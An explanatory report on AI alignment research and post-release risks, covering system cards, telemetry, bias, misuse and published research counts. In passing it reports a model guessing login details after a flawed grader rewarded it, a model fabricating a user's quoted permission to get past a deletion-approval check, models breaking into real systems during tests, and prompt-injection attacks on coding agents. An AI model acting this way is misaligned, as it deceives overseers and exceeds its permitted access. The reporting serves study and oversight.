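# AI alignment research and the risks that appear after release: bias, misuse and behaviour in use

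## What is checked before an AI system is released, and what happens after

AI alignment research aims to make an AI model's behaviour match what its developers, its users or society intend. Researchers do most of this work on the model itself, by adjusting its training, studying its inner workings and testing it before release. They now work mainly on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text and are used to run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

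After an AI system is released, people bring it requests that no tester thought of, other companies build it into products that its developer did not design, and some users intend harm. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, argued that the leading AI companies concentrate their research on the period before release and neglect what comes later. Judging that claim requires knowing what a developer checks before release and who can watch the system afterwards.

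### One model, from training to release

Claude Fable 5.1 is a convenient example because its developer, the American AI company Anthropic, documented it at length. Anthropic released the model at the start of September 2026 with a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and known risks. It released a successor ten weeks later.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company first trained the model on text from the public web, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. This stage, called pretraining, gives a model its general knowledge. Post-training, which includes alignment training, then turns the model into an assistant whose behaviour fits a written statement of values that Anthropic calls Claude's constitution. In one part of post-training, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and an automatic grader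 rewards good attempts.

Only the developer can watch a model pick up bad habits during training, and outsiders know about the following case because Anthropic chose to publish it. In some of the exercises that taught a model to operate a computer, Anthropic noticed that the grader was rewarding it for guessing login details. About half of these exercises encouraged cheating or left room for it, and the company removed them from future training runs. The habit had already spread beyond them. When Anthropic gave the model new exercises with a login screen, it tried to guess the details every time, as did the company's other models.

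The next step is pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model or system before its release to users. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house. In one set, testers gave the model harmful requests in seven languages. In another, a second AI model was used to check for deception, help with misuse and other bad behaviour in about 4,100 simulated sessions. Outside organisations also tested versions of the model, with access limited by their arrangements with Anthropic. The alignment tests focused much more on the model itself than on the products in which people would use it.

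Anthropic made the release decision itself, with the outside testers' findings as one input. It did so under its Responsible Scaling Policy, an example of a frontier safety framework, which is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It still released the general version, with filters on biology.

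### Who can watch the model in use

After release the model reaches people by several routes, and the view differs on each.

A developer controls nearly everything in its own app and keeps the records of all conversations, while each user sees only their own. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company stores consumers' conversations for safety purposes.

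Other firms reach the model through an API, a connection over which their software sends requests and receives answers. A firm that uses the model in a product, a workplace or a public service is called a deployer, while the firm that builds the model is the developer. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the software firm Cognition told OpenAI that it was building the model into its coding assistant, Devin, the same day. The deployer writes the instructions and knows its customers, while the developer sees the requests but often doesn't know what the finished product looks like or what happened to the answers.

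The developer's contracts with its customers determine how long it can look at those requests. Some of Anthropic's business customers used to have "zero data retention", under which the company kept no prompts or responses. Since June 2026 it has by default stored both for at least 30 days on its most capable models, including when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, this is because some misuse shows up only across many requests. In late November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers can now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. This compromise suggests that businesses with strict privacy duties objected less to monitoring than to where the records would be stored.

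A model can also work as an agent, using tools to run commands, browse websites and edit files. The records that a running system produces (prompts, outputs, tool calls, errors, user feedback) are called telemetry, and agents produce more of it. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began monitoring all tool-using traffic from outside customers for misaligned behaviour, as it already did with its own staff's use, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

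Almost none of this reaches independent researchers. Strauss and colleagues describe them as relying on incidents reported in the press and a few old or heavily aggregated collections of chats. A person affected by an AI system, such as a job applicant whose letter a chatbot has summarised, may not know that one was used.

### Bias, misuse and in-market behaviour

Bias here means systematic, unjustified differences in how a system treats different groups of people, or in how well it works for them. For example, an AI recruiting assistant is biased if it ranks the same CV lower under a foreign-sounding name. Developers test for bias before release, and Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a standard question-answering test for it. That test cannot cover the instructions, job descriptions and applications that a particular recruiter gives the system.

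Misuse is the use of a system by people who intend harm. A common example is a fraudster who has a chatbot write a convincing message that appears to come from the victim's bank. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) lists fraud and sophisticated cyberattacks among recent attempts at misuse, some of them by people using credentials stolen from business customers. To the developer, those requests appeared to come from legitimate accounts.

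In-market behaviour is what a released system does with real users, including effects that build up over time. Suppose someone consults a chatbot every evening about a quarrel with their sister, and it always takes their side. A tester who read any one of the answers might well approve it. Any harm would come from the combined effect of the answers, which nobody intended.

### Why the same model behaves differently after release

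A model is the trained network, a very large file of numbers called weights. A system is the model together with the instructions, filters, tools, documents and user interface around it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two systems built on the same model. Their weights are identical, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations.

The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, is the easiest part of a system to change. Anthropic ran the same tests on Fable 5.1 twice, once through the API with no system prompt and once with a near-final version of the system prompt from its app.

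| Test of Fable 5.1 | Bare API | With the app's system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful single requests: harmless answers | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Longer conversations on suicide and self-harm: appropriate throughout | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Harmless requests on sensitive subjects: refusals | 0% | 0.34% |

On single requests, a few paragraphs of instructions cut the share of harmful answers by a factor of about eleven but caused a few needless refusals. The grading was strict, and many of the answers that failed discouraged the harmful act but gave too much detail. Neither column includes the further filters that Anthropic applies in production, so the figures overstate how many harmful answers a user would see. The gap still matters to firms that build on the API, because they start from the left-hand column and have to write their own instructions. Anthropic urges these firms to add such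 safeguards, but Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how many do, or how well.

Filters can also change which model answers a request. When a filter on Fable 5.1 detects a request about hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Gray Swan, a security-testing firm, attacked Fable 5.1 during coding tasks by hiding malicious instructions in material that the model would read. Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response. The attacks worked on nearly 10% of the requests that Opus 4.8 handled and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Such handovers are rare in ordinary use. When Anthropic launched the previous version, Fable 5, its early data showed none in more than 95% of sessions. The test result was accurate for the system Gray Swan attacked, but it mostly reflected the behaviour of Opus 4.8, which rarely answers the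 typical customer's requests.

Deployers also make their own changes to a system. With retrieval, the system fetches documents, such as an airline's refund rules, and adds them to the model's input, so an outdated page leads to a wrong answer even though the model has not changed. With fine-tuning, the deployer trains the model further on its own examples, which changes the weights and may weaken behaviour learned in alignment training. Strauss and colleagues list both among the reasons that systems behave differently in use than in the laboratory.

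In Anthropic's tests of longer conversations, an AI model plays the user, following a specification that the company's policy experts wrote. Even in these tests, reviewers saw Fable 5.1 sometimes loosen a limit it had set earlier in the same conversation. Real users have longer conversations, return the next day and learn from one another which phrasings work.

### Where testing and use overlap

AI systems are now released in stages, so no single moment separates "before" release from "after". *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines "post-deployment" loosely, as the period after a system enters "at least partial working operation". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), a limited set of organisations got GPT-6 Astra first,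 and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. Some customers start even earlier. During what Anthropic calls early testing, the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to carry out a change across 50 million lines of its code.

The developer's own staff are usually the first users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that "during prerelease testing" the new model helped the company's engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Such use is arguably already deployment under NIST's definition, and problems can arise during it. While monitoring its staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which the model needed a user's explicit approval before deleting something and made up a quotation from the user giving permission. The company found such workarounds in fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs it monitored.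 Because of the risk of problems during internal use, OpenAI has moved some of its checks earlier, and a model in the Astra class must now pass an alignment evaluation before employees may use it.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models broke into the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. It attributes the break-ins to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the test environment connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute also reported unauthorised actions by a model that had deliberately been given internet access.

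A system keeps changing after launch. Tests of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June exposed weaknesses in child safety. Anthropic dealt with most of them by rewriting its app's system prompt and left the model itself for later training. Firms using the model through the API would not have received that fix automatically. Even professional testers miss some changes. Anthropic altered a default setting so that its newer models reason before answering unless told otherwise. Gray Swan, which ran tests for Anthropic's earlier system cards, had not allowed for this, so some of its runs labelled "without thinking" came from models that had been thinking. An ordinary deployer, who probably runs far fewer tests, is less likely to notice such a change.

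### Three claims in one

The complaint that AI safety work stops too early combines three different claims, and evidence for one does not support the others.

Strauss and colleagues argue that researchers study too little of what happens after release, based on a count of 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI. This count measures what companies publish, so it misses the work of teams that monitor live traffic but publish nothing.

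Another complaint is that too little is visible. Developers hold the telemetry, deployers know the context of use, and independent researchers have access to neither. Even the companies' own information is incomplete, and NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Rao and colleagues, lists fragmented logging among the obstacles to monitoring.

Finally, companies report too little of what they do see. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is one in which it could have but did not. A developer may know of hundreds of incidents or near misses and have no duty to tell anyone. Strauss and colleagues contrast this with American banks, which must by law report suspicious transactions. The same law protects them from lawsuits over reports made in good faith.

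Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A company might see much of how its system behaves in use and publish none of it. Companies might also be legally required to report harms that no one's records would show. More research funding would do little to solve either problem.

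## What researchers and companies publish: counts of papers and evaluation reports

The claim about research is the easiest of the three to test, because anyone can count papers. Several teams have done so since 2025, and they agree that the published literature contains little evidence from AI systems in use. They agree much less on how little, because each team collected different papers and defined "safety research" in its own way.

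### How Strauss and colleagues counted

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, which produces text or images. Each paper had at least one author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). Most came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. OpenAlex has no papers by Anthropic, so the team also copied the research pages of Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

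To find the safety research, the team kept papers with a word such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "evaluation" in the title or abstract, which removed about half. An OpenAI language model then rejected about two-thirds of the rest, leaving 1,178. A model also sorted these papers into eight categories, including alignment, testing and evaluation, ethics and bias, and post-deployment risks. The team does not report that people checked these labels. Each paper could go into only one category, so some placements were odd. For example, several papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user too readily, went under alignment, although sycophancy is also a good example of behaviour that matters in use.

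Many AI papers have dozens of authors at several institutions, so the team divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half the paper and half its citations. Counted this way, the universities had 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527. Safety and reliability made up 12% of the universities' papers and 16% of the companies'. The companies' safety work concentrated on alignment and testing, while ethics and bias was far more prominent at the universities.

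The companies' choices about what to study have wide influence because their papers are cited often. Their generative AI papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

The best-known result comes from the team's separate keyword search of titles and abstracts for eight high-risk subjects. The table gives the number of papers, adjusted for authorship, and, in brackets, their share of all that group's generative AI papers.

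| Subject | Examples of the words searched for | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | hospital, clinician, health insurance | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | misinformation, phishing, spam | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | finance, financial | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy | hallucinations, coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Effects on behaviour | sycophancy, persuasion, addictive | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
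| Commercial use | adverts, marketing, hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Disclosure | model cards, audits | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Copyright | copyright law, data attribution | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Strauss and colleagues count 217 university papers and 67 company papers on the eight subjects, or 6% and 4%. They conclude that the companies "severely neglect" the risks of deployment.

### What the 4% measures

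The 4% is a share of everything the five companies published on generative AI, most of which had nothing to do with safety. It also counts papers by subject alone, so it can include a paper on summarising financial reports that has nothing on risk, or a laboratory phishing experiment in which nobody received a real phishing email. Strauss and colleagues classed only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones as safety research, and about two in five across all eight subjects. The papers they classed this way would make up roughly a sixth of all the safety research in the collection, which seems much less damning than 4%.

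The difference between companies and universities is also small, and it comes almost entirely from medicine, misinformation and finance. The two groups' shares are nearly equal on effects on behaviour, disclosure and copyright, and the companies' share on accuracy is twice the universities'. By this measure, universities neglect deployment nearly as much as companies do, which doesn't fit well with the team's view that commercial incentives explain much of the gap.

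The published word lists are narrow. The medical list lacks "patient" and "diagnosis", the finance list lacks "credit" and "loan", and no list includes "fraud", "malware", "bias" or "discrimination". A study of unfair treatment in a recruiting tool would count only because of the word "hiring", and a study of unfair treatment by a general chatbot would probably not count at all. The 4% therefore doesn't measure research on bias, though people could easily think it does. The team's findings on bias come from sorting papers into eight categories.

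The team treats testing and evaluation as mostly research on models before release, but some of these papers study systems in use. It used two language models to estimate how many did so substantively, for example through telemetry, user studies or live monitoring. The estimates ranged from 15% to 35%, with little difference between companies and universities, though many papers were left unclassified. The team's main comparison therefore counts a fair amount of work on deployment as pre-release research.

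The count understates what the companies published because it omits some important documents. The team excluded system cards, so Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, which includes a bias test and an account of problems during internal use, would not have counted. The team also did not collect papers from Meta's website, and it found that the final version of one of OpenAI's best-known alignment papers, with 13,000 citations, was missing from the data. Including that paper would have made the companies' output look even more concentrated on alignment.

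The count is also getting old. It ends in March 2025, a year and a half before OpenAI began monitoring all of its outside customers' tool-using traffic. The peer-reviewed version, which Strauss and colleagues published in *IEEE Access* in 2026, has the same numbers and end date.

### Conference papers up to 2025

Machine learning researchers publish much of their important work at conferences. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, analysed 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Silva was testing an argument from Black studies that the AI safety field treats harm to some people as catastrophe and harm to Black people as mere "bias". The data are also relevant to what safety researchers use as evidence more generally.

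A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety, AI ethics, reliability and explanation, and general machine learning. A second pass removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side issue. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total throughout, and safety papers overtook them in 2025.

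The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled and fairness stayed close to 40% of them, so research on bias grew in absolute terms. The conference literature as a whole has not turned away from bias, though the large companies may have. It has also added a great deal of research on other topics.

Silva also recorded the methods and evidence behind each paper. One paper can appear in several rows of the table.

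| Method or evidence | Safety papers (2,182) | Ethics papers (4,226) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Audits of a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |

The 0.8% amounts to about 17 papers in six years. The definitions partly explain why the number is so low. Silva assigned work on social bias in language models to ethics unless researchers studied it mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. The definition of ethics also refers to harms "usually in systems deployed or deployable today", so papers about deployed systems tended to go there. Research on the reliability of deployed models went into the reliability class, where nobody recorded the type of evidence.

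Silva acknowledges this problem for race, calling the finding that race research counts as ethics "partly true by construction". The argument about race therefore rests on measures that do not depend on the class, such as the words authors use for a racial harm, but the figure for deployed systems is not backed by such measures.

Combining the safety and ethics papers avoids having to draw a line between them. Of the 6,408 papers in the two classes, about 220, or roughly 3.4%, draw on deployed systems, and the share is under 5% even among the ethics papers alone. The combined figure is more solid because it does not depend on how safety is defined. It may still be somewhat low, because the model read only abstracts and so missed evidence described only in the body of a paper. Silva checked many of the labels with a second language model and read the cases in which the two disagreed, but reports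 no results from such a check for the labels on evidence.

In Silva's list of topics, three subjects make up 72% of the safety papers: interpretability, which is the study of a model's inner workings; red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses; and alignment training. Monitoring was the main subject of only 18 papers, and auditing of 13. The catastrophic risks that dominate public debate were nearly as rare. Tests for dangerous capabilities, work on scheming and deception, methods for controlling untrustworthy models and research on biological risk came to 28 papers in total. These conferences mostly publish technical work on the model, and little on either catastrophic risks or everyday use. Company researchers often release their work on catastrophic risks outside conferences, so the count of 28 probably understates the amount of such work.

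Silva lists several papers on bias that would interest any alignment researcher because they found that safety measures themselves harmed particular groups, especially speakers of African American English. The measures included methods for making models less toxic, hate speech classifiers and, in a 2025 paper, alignment training. All of these papers present their findings as ethics. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race in the abstract, and none named Black communities.

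### How much depends on the word "safety"

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted papers from many of the same conferences using a broader definition of safety, which included robustness and most work on explaining models. Silva compared the two sets of labels on the 4,317 papers that appear in both. The labels matched well on ethics, but Silva's method classed only 27% of Roytburg and Miller's 1,882 safety papers as safety. It classed 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and the rest as ethics. The percentage of papers counted as safety can therefore vary severalfold depending on the definition.

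The broadest review is an older one, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), which examined whether safety research is about preventing human extinction, as both its supporters and its critics often assume. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases for papers on AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", followed up the references of 11 influential papers, and read the 2,783 candidates to narrow them to 383. Most dealt with practical problems. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, meaning unusual or corrupted data that make a system fail, and the second largest concerned a "lack of monitoring".

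Monitoring's second place is less encouraging than it looks for anyone worried about the time after release, because the review's monitoring category includes efforts to open the "black box" of a neural network, and the two papers it gives as representative both concern methods for interpreting a model. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers that applied to only one field, because they wanted findings of general value. That rule would remove much of the research on how an AI system performs in a particular hospital or bank. They closed their search in November 2023, and they warn that work outside peer-reviewed publications is mostly missing.

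The review shows that safety researchers think about more than extinction. This is consistent with the low figures for deployment, because a field can cover many practical problems and still study nearly all of them in the laboratory.

If most of the evidence from deployed systems comes from people who call their work ethics, it matters whether alignment researchers work with them. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences and found that 83% of the links between co-authors stayed within one field. Just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields, so those links depend on a small number of people.

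The division is probably less clear than it looks from those figures. Roytburg and Miller labelled papers and authors by keywords, and left out everyone with only one paper in the collection. Of the 4,564 authors who remained, 51% had used terms from both fields. The collection also lacked the proceedings of two of the largest conferences in 2025. Researchers can also read work by people they never co-author papers with.

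Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for that kind of contact in 3,555 papers. The collection ran to July 2025 and included preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, which the conference counts leave out. A language model scored how seriously each paper addressed the other field's concerns, and 95.4% fell into the study's "disengagement" category. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe this as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores cannot distinguish refusal from irrelevance, since someone who improves a method for training a model may have no reason to discuss discrimination law. The analysis also found concerns that both fields share, including transparency and weak governance, so the obstacle seems to be habit more than a lack of common problems.

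### What developers report about bias

Developers also publish safety work in the reports they issue when they release a model. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared 186 of these reports with 248 other sources published after release, mostly studies and public rankings by outsiders. They scored each source on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and unequal performance between groups. A source got 0 if it contained no evaluation of the subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for a full account.

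Developers' own reporting scored 0.77 on average, and outside evaluations scored 2.64. The gap is real, but the way the studies were selected favours the outside evaluations. Reuel and colleagues found these by searching for evaluations of subjects such as bias and privacy, so they would rarely have included a study with nothing on the subject. A release report covers a model more generally and scores zero for each subject it omits.

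Of the 186 release reports, 125 (67%) included no evaluation of bias. The other 61 averaged a respectable 2.1 or so. Developers who report on bias usually give actual results, and most of the shortfall comes from those who publish nothing about it.

The scores for bias fell over time. The averages in this table follow from the quarterly figures that Reuel and colleagues published.

| Period of release | Release reports | Average score for bias |
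|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 |
| January to March 2025 | 14 | 0.57 |
| April to June 2025 | 22 | 0.32 |
| July to September 2025 | 11 | 1.09 |

Part of the fall could come from new developers entering the market, some of whom have never reported on bias. Reuel and colleagues therefore also compared successive models from the same developer. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest. The researchers saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic, and one developer they interviewed confirmed that bias had become a lower priority.

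In the third quarter of 2025 the score recovered to a higher level than in any quarter since early 2023. This may mean little, because the quarter covers only 11 models and two or three thorough reports can move the average. The team was also still collecting reports during that quarter and may have missed some. Reporting on bias probably became thinner in 2024 and the first half of 2025, but it is too early to tell whether it has improved since.

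These scores measure how fully someone described an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was, so a detailed account of a poor test could get a 3. Reuel and colleagues also considered only properties of the model that a tester can examine without knowing how anyone will use it. Most of the 248 later sources are "post-release" only by date. An outsider who runs a standard bias test on a model six months after launch adds valuable independent scrutiny but learns nothing about how a recruiter's or a hospital's system treats people.

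### What large companies acknowledge

Companies in general mention discrimination more than any other AI risk. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched annual reports, AI policies and other public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 risks. Of the top 100 companies, 41% acknowledged discrimination, 35% weapons and cyberattacks, and 29% fraud and scams. Only 2% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system acts against human goals or values. About a third acknowledged no AI risk.

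The order is the same among the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, of which 11 acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment. In their research papers, the order is almost reversed, with alignment prominent and bias not. A company's lawyers and researchers write for different readers, and a statement about discrimination in an annual report may reflect decades of equality law more than current work on AI. Either way, companies don't publish so few papers on bias because they are unaware of the problem.

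Companies acknowledge risks much less often when the risks are specific to a system in use. Saeri and colleagues counted "unequal performance" separately from discrimination. Their example is a hospital's AI model that diagnoses skin cancer less accurately on darker skin. Only 4% of the top 100 companies acknowledged that risk, and 6% acknowledged that people might rely on AI too much or use it unsafely.

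To count as acknowledging a risk, a company only had to state publicly that the risk exists or is relevant. Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported some action against AI risks, but they rarely gave enough detail for the team to tell which risk an action addressed. The sample also left out developers that were not publicly traded in December 2025, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Work that never becomes a paper

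Counts of papers and evaluation reports leave out research on bias in deployed systems that improves a product but is never published. For example, an engineer at a chatbot company might notice that a safety filter blocks harmless messages in Welsh far more often than in English, and adjust the filter that afternoon without publishing anything.

Nobody outside the companies knows how common such work is, but some evidence suggests that they do far more of it than they publish. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their collection, although they describe content moderation as widely deployed. Companies were running these filters on an enormous number of conversations and must have had some way of deciding whether they worked. The four papers therefore reflect how little the public can learn about filters and are a poor guide to how much the companies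 know.

Publication trends are just as hard to interpret. Strauss and colleagues saw a broad fall in public papers on generative AI between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind, and cite press reports that DeepMind may be holding research back for competitive reasons. A company that publishes less of everything will publish fewer papers on deployment, even if its staff are doing more of that work. Counting papers can also lead readers to overestimate a company's work on these risks, because it can publish a careful study of bias without changing its product.

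Companies can also choose which results to release. If a company tests its hiring assistant for bias, finds that it marks down older applicants, and doesn't publish the result, it scores zero in every count described here, the same as a company that never ran the test.

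## Why attention concentrates before release

The imbalance in published research has several possible explanations, just as a company that never publishes a test may be hiding a bad result or may have staff who were too busy to write it up. Companies may fear lawsuits and bad publicity, and researchers may worry mostly about catastrophes. Tests are also easier to run than studies of real use, and someone can still block a model at the point of release. These explanations can all be true at once, but the first two address why certain risks get little attention, and the last two address why the attention comes early.

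### Commercial incentives and liability

Strauss and colleagues think companies concentrate on research before release mainly because of money. A company that studies whether its chatbot makes lonely teenagers more dependent on it has to pay for the research, and the result may put off customers or attract a regulator. The study could also be used as evidence in court. If the company's logs show its product harmed someone, and a memo shows staff had noticed, the victim's lawyers will want both. A failed test before release carries less legal risk because no customer has yet used the model. Strauss and colleagues therefore suggest a "safe harbour", which would protect companies from some liability if they opened their records to researchers.

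The liability argument is mostly inference, and Strauss and colleagues write only that disclosure "may expose" companies. It also explains secrecy better than a lack of study. OpenAI now monitors all of its outside customers' tool-using traffic, even though this creates the kind of record a claimant would ask for. Refusing to look for problems also carries legal risk, since a court may ask why a company ignored a danger it could easily have found.

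Reuel and colleagues gathered more direct evidence on motives in autumn 2025, when they interviewed ten people who build models, evaluate them or work on their governance. Five worked at for-profit companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. One interviewee, who worked on model design at an American for-profit company, said that bias gets reasonable consideration but isn't a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". The same person said that evaluations often run only if they help a product to be adopted, if they affect business metrics or "if regulation forces us".

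"Downplay" could mean doing less work on bias or only talking about it less. If bias still gets reasonable consideration, this company may be doing more than it publishes. The two most quotable remarks in the study come from one person at one company.

Other interviewees talked about reputation. A university evaluator said that companies concentrate on toxic output because their risk management already covers it, while bias and unequal performance seem less likely to embarrass them. The release reports fit this account. In each of the eight quarters from October 2023 to September 2025, they covered "sensitive content", such as hate speech, in more detail on average than bias. OpenAI's reports are an exception, averaging 1.47 out of 3 for bias and 1.29 for sensitive content.

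Energy use is a useful comparison because developers know how to report it and used to do so. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. An interviewee at a Canadian company said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies report nothing to avoid looking bad. The decline is therefore more likely due to a change in incentives than to the difficulty of reporting.

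Ten interviews can't establish how common any of these motives is. Reuel and colleagues found the participants through their own contacts and referrals, and one member of the team picked the quotations. The interviewers also showed people charts of the trends before asking for explanations, which may have prompted some to explain a decline they had never noticed. The questions were about evaluating models and reporting the results, so the answers are better evidence on why bias gets little attention than on why companies publish so little about systems in use.

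### Concern about catastrophic risk

Anyone who thinks that AI might kill most of humanity has a reason to rank discrimination lower. Silva quotes two people who did so in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that AI replacing humans as the "apex intelligence" was a more serious threat than bias. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with such risks, argued that other issues will stop mattering once everyone is dead.

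Frontier safety frameworks contain a similar ranking. According to Silva, the capabilities that trigger safeguards are mostly those that would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, those useful for cyberattacks, and those that could lead to humans losing control of an AI system.

GPT-6 Astra, for example, reached one of these thresholds. OpenAI classed its hacking ability as "critical", meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing and limited the strongest hacking capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

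Most frameworks have no equivalent for discrimination. If a developer found that its model gave Black users worse advice about housing or jobs, a typical framework would not require it to do anything, although equality law might. Silva notes two exceptions. The chipmaker NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee for mandatory review. The framework of Cohere, which develops models for businesses, covers harm in ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes.

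The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, has also moved away from bias. The first edition, in 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the second to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They explain that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including a new United Nations scientific panel, are assessing the broader concerns.

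That is a division of labour, and Bengio and colleagues don't claim that bias matters less. The narrower report also covers more than catastrophes. Its chapters on fraud, manipulation, unreliable systems and people's loss of autonomy all concern systems in use. Still, it has less about discrimination, so governments that rely on it will need other sources on that subject.

Silva argues that the frameworks shape the whole field because they determine which evaluations companies build, and therefore which research gets funded and published. Anyone can read the frameworks, but their effect on research is an inference. That inference must also be reconciled with Silva's own count, in which conference papers on catastrophic risks were rare.

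Fear of catastrophe also leads to work after release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, describes how the company responded to early evidence about Astra's hacking ability partly by expanding its monitoring of models' reasoning. Concern about catastrophe can explain why a company watches for hackers more closely than for discrimination, but not why so little published research deals with systems in use.

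### Convenience and access to data

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a method of scoring the answers. A doctoral student can download one, run it on ten models in an afternoon and compare the results with published ones. To study how a chatbot treats real benefit claimants, the same student needs permission from the agency that runs it, consent or some other legal basis for reading the conversations, and probably a year. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks, so a newer model might well be out before the study began to collect data.

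Outsiders mostly can't get the data. Strauss and colleagues list what only the companies have: logs of how models respond to different people, internal reports of safety failures, the data used for fine-tuning, and their own performance measurements. That leaves outsiders with public benchmarks, which helps to explain why nearly all of Silva's safety papers used automated metrics.

Several of the people Reuel and colleagues interviewed also described practical obstacles. An evaluator at a French company said that designing new ways to measure social effects takes an enormous amount of time, and someone at a non-profit mentioned a shortage of research staff. The university evaluator said that bias is "very contextual" and that "there are no evals" for it. Standard bias tests do exist, so the second claim is literally false, but it fairly describes bias that depends on the setting.

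Monitoring is expensive even for a company that has the data. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A company can run a benchmark once per model version, but it has to pay for monitoring as long as people use the product.

### Release as a point of control

A release has a date, and a small number of people can call it off. After release, decisions are spread among the developer, cloud providers, thousands of deployers and millions of users. Anyone who wants their findings to change what happens therefore has good reason to produce them before the release decision.

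In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with access approved customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models with added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

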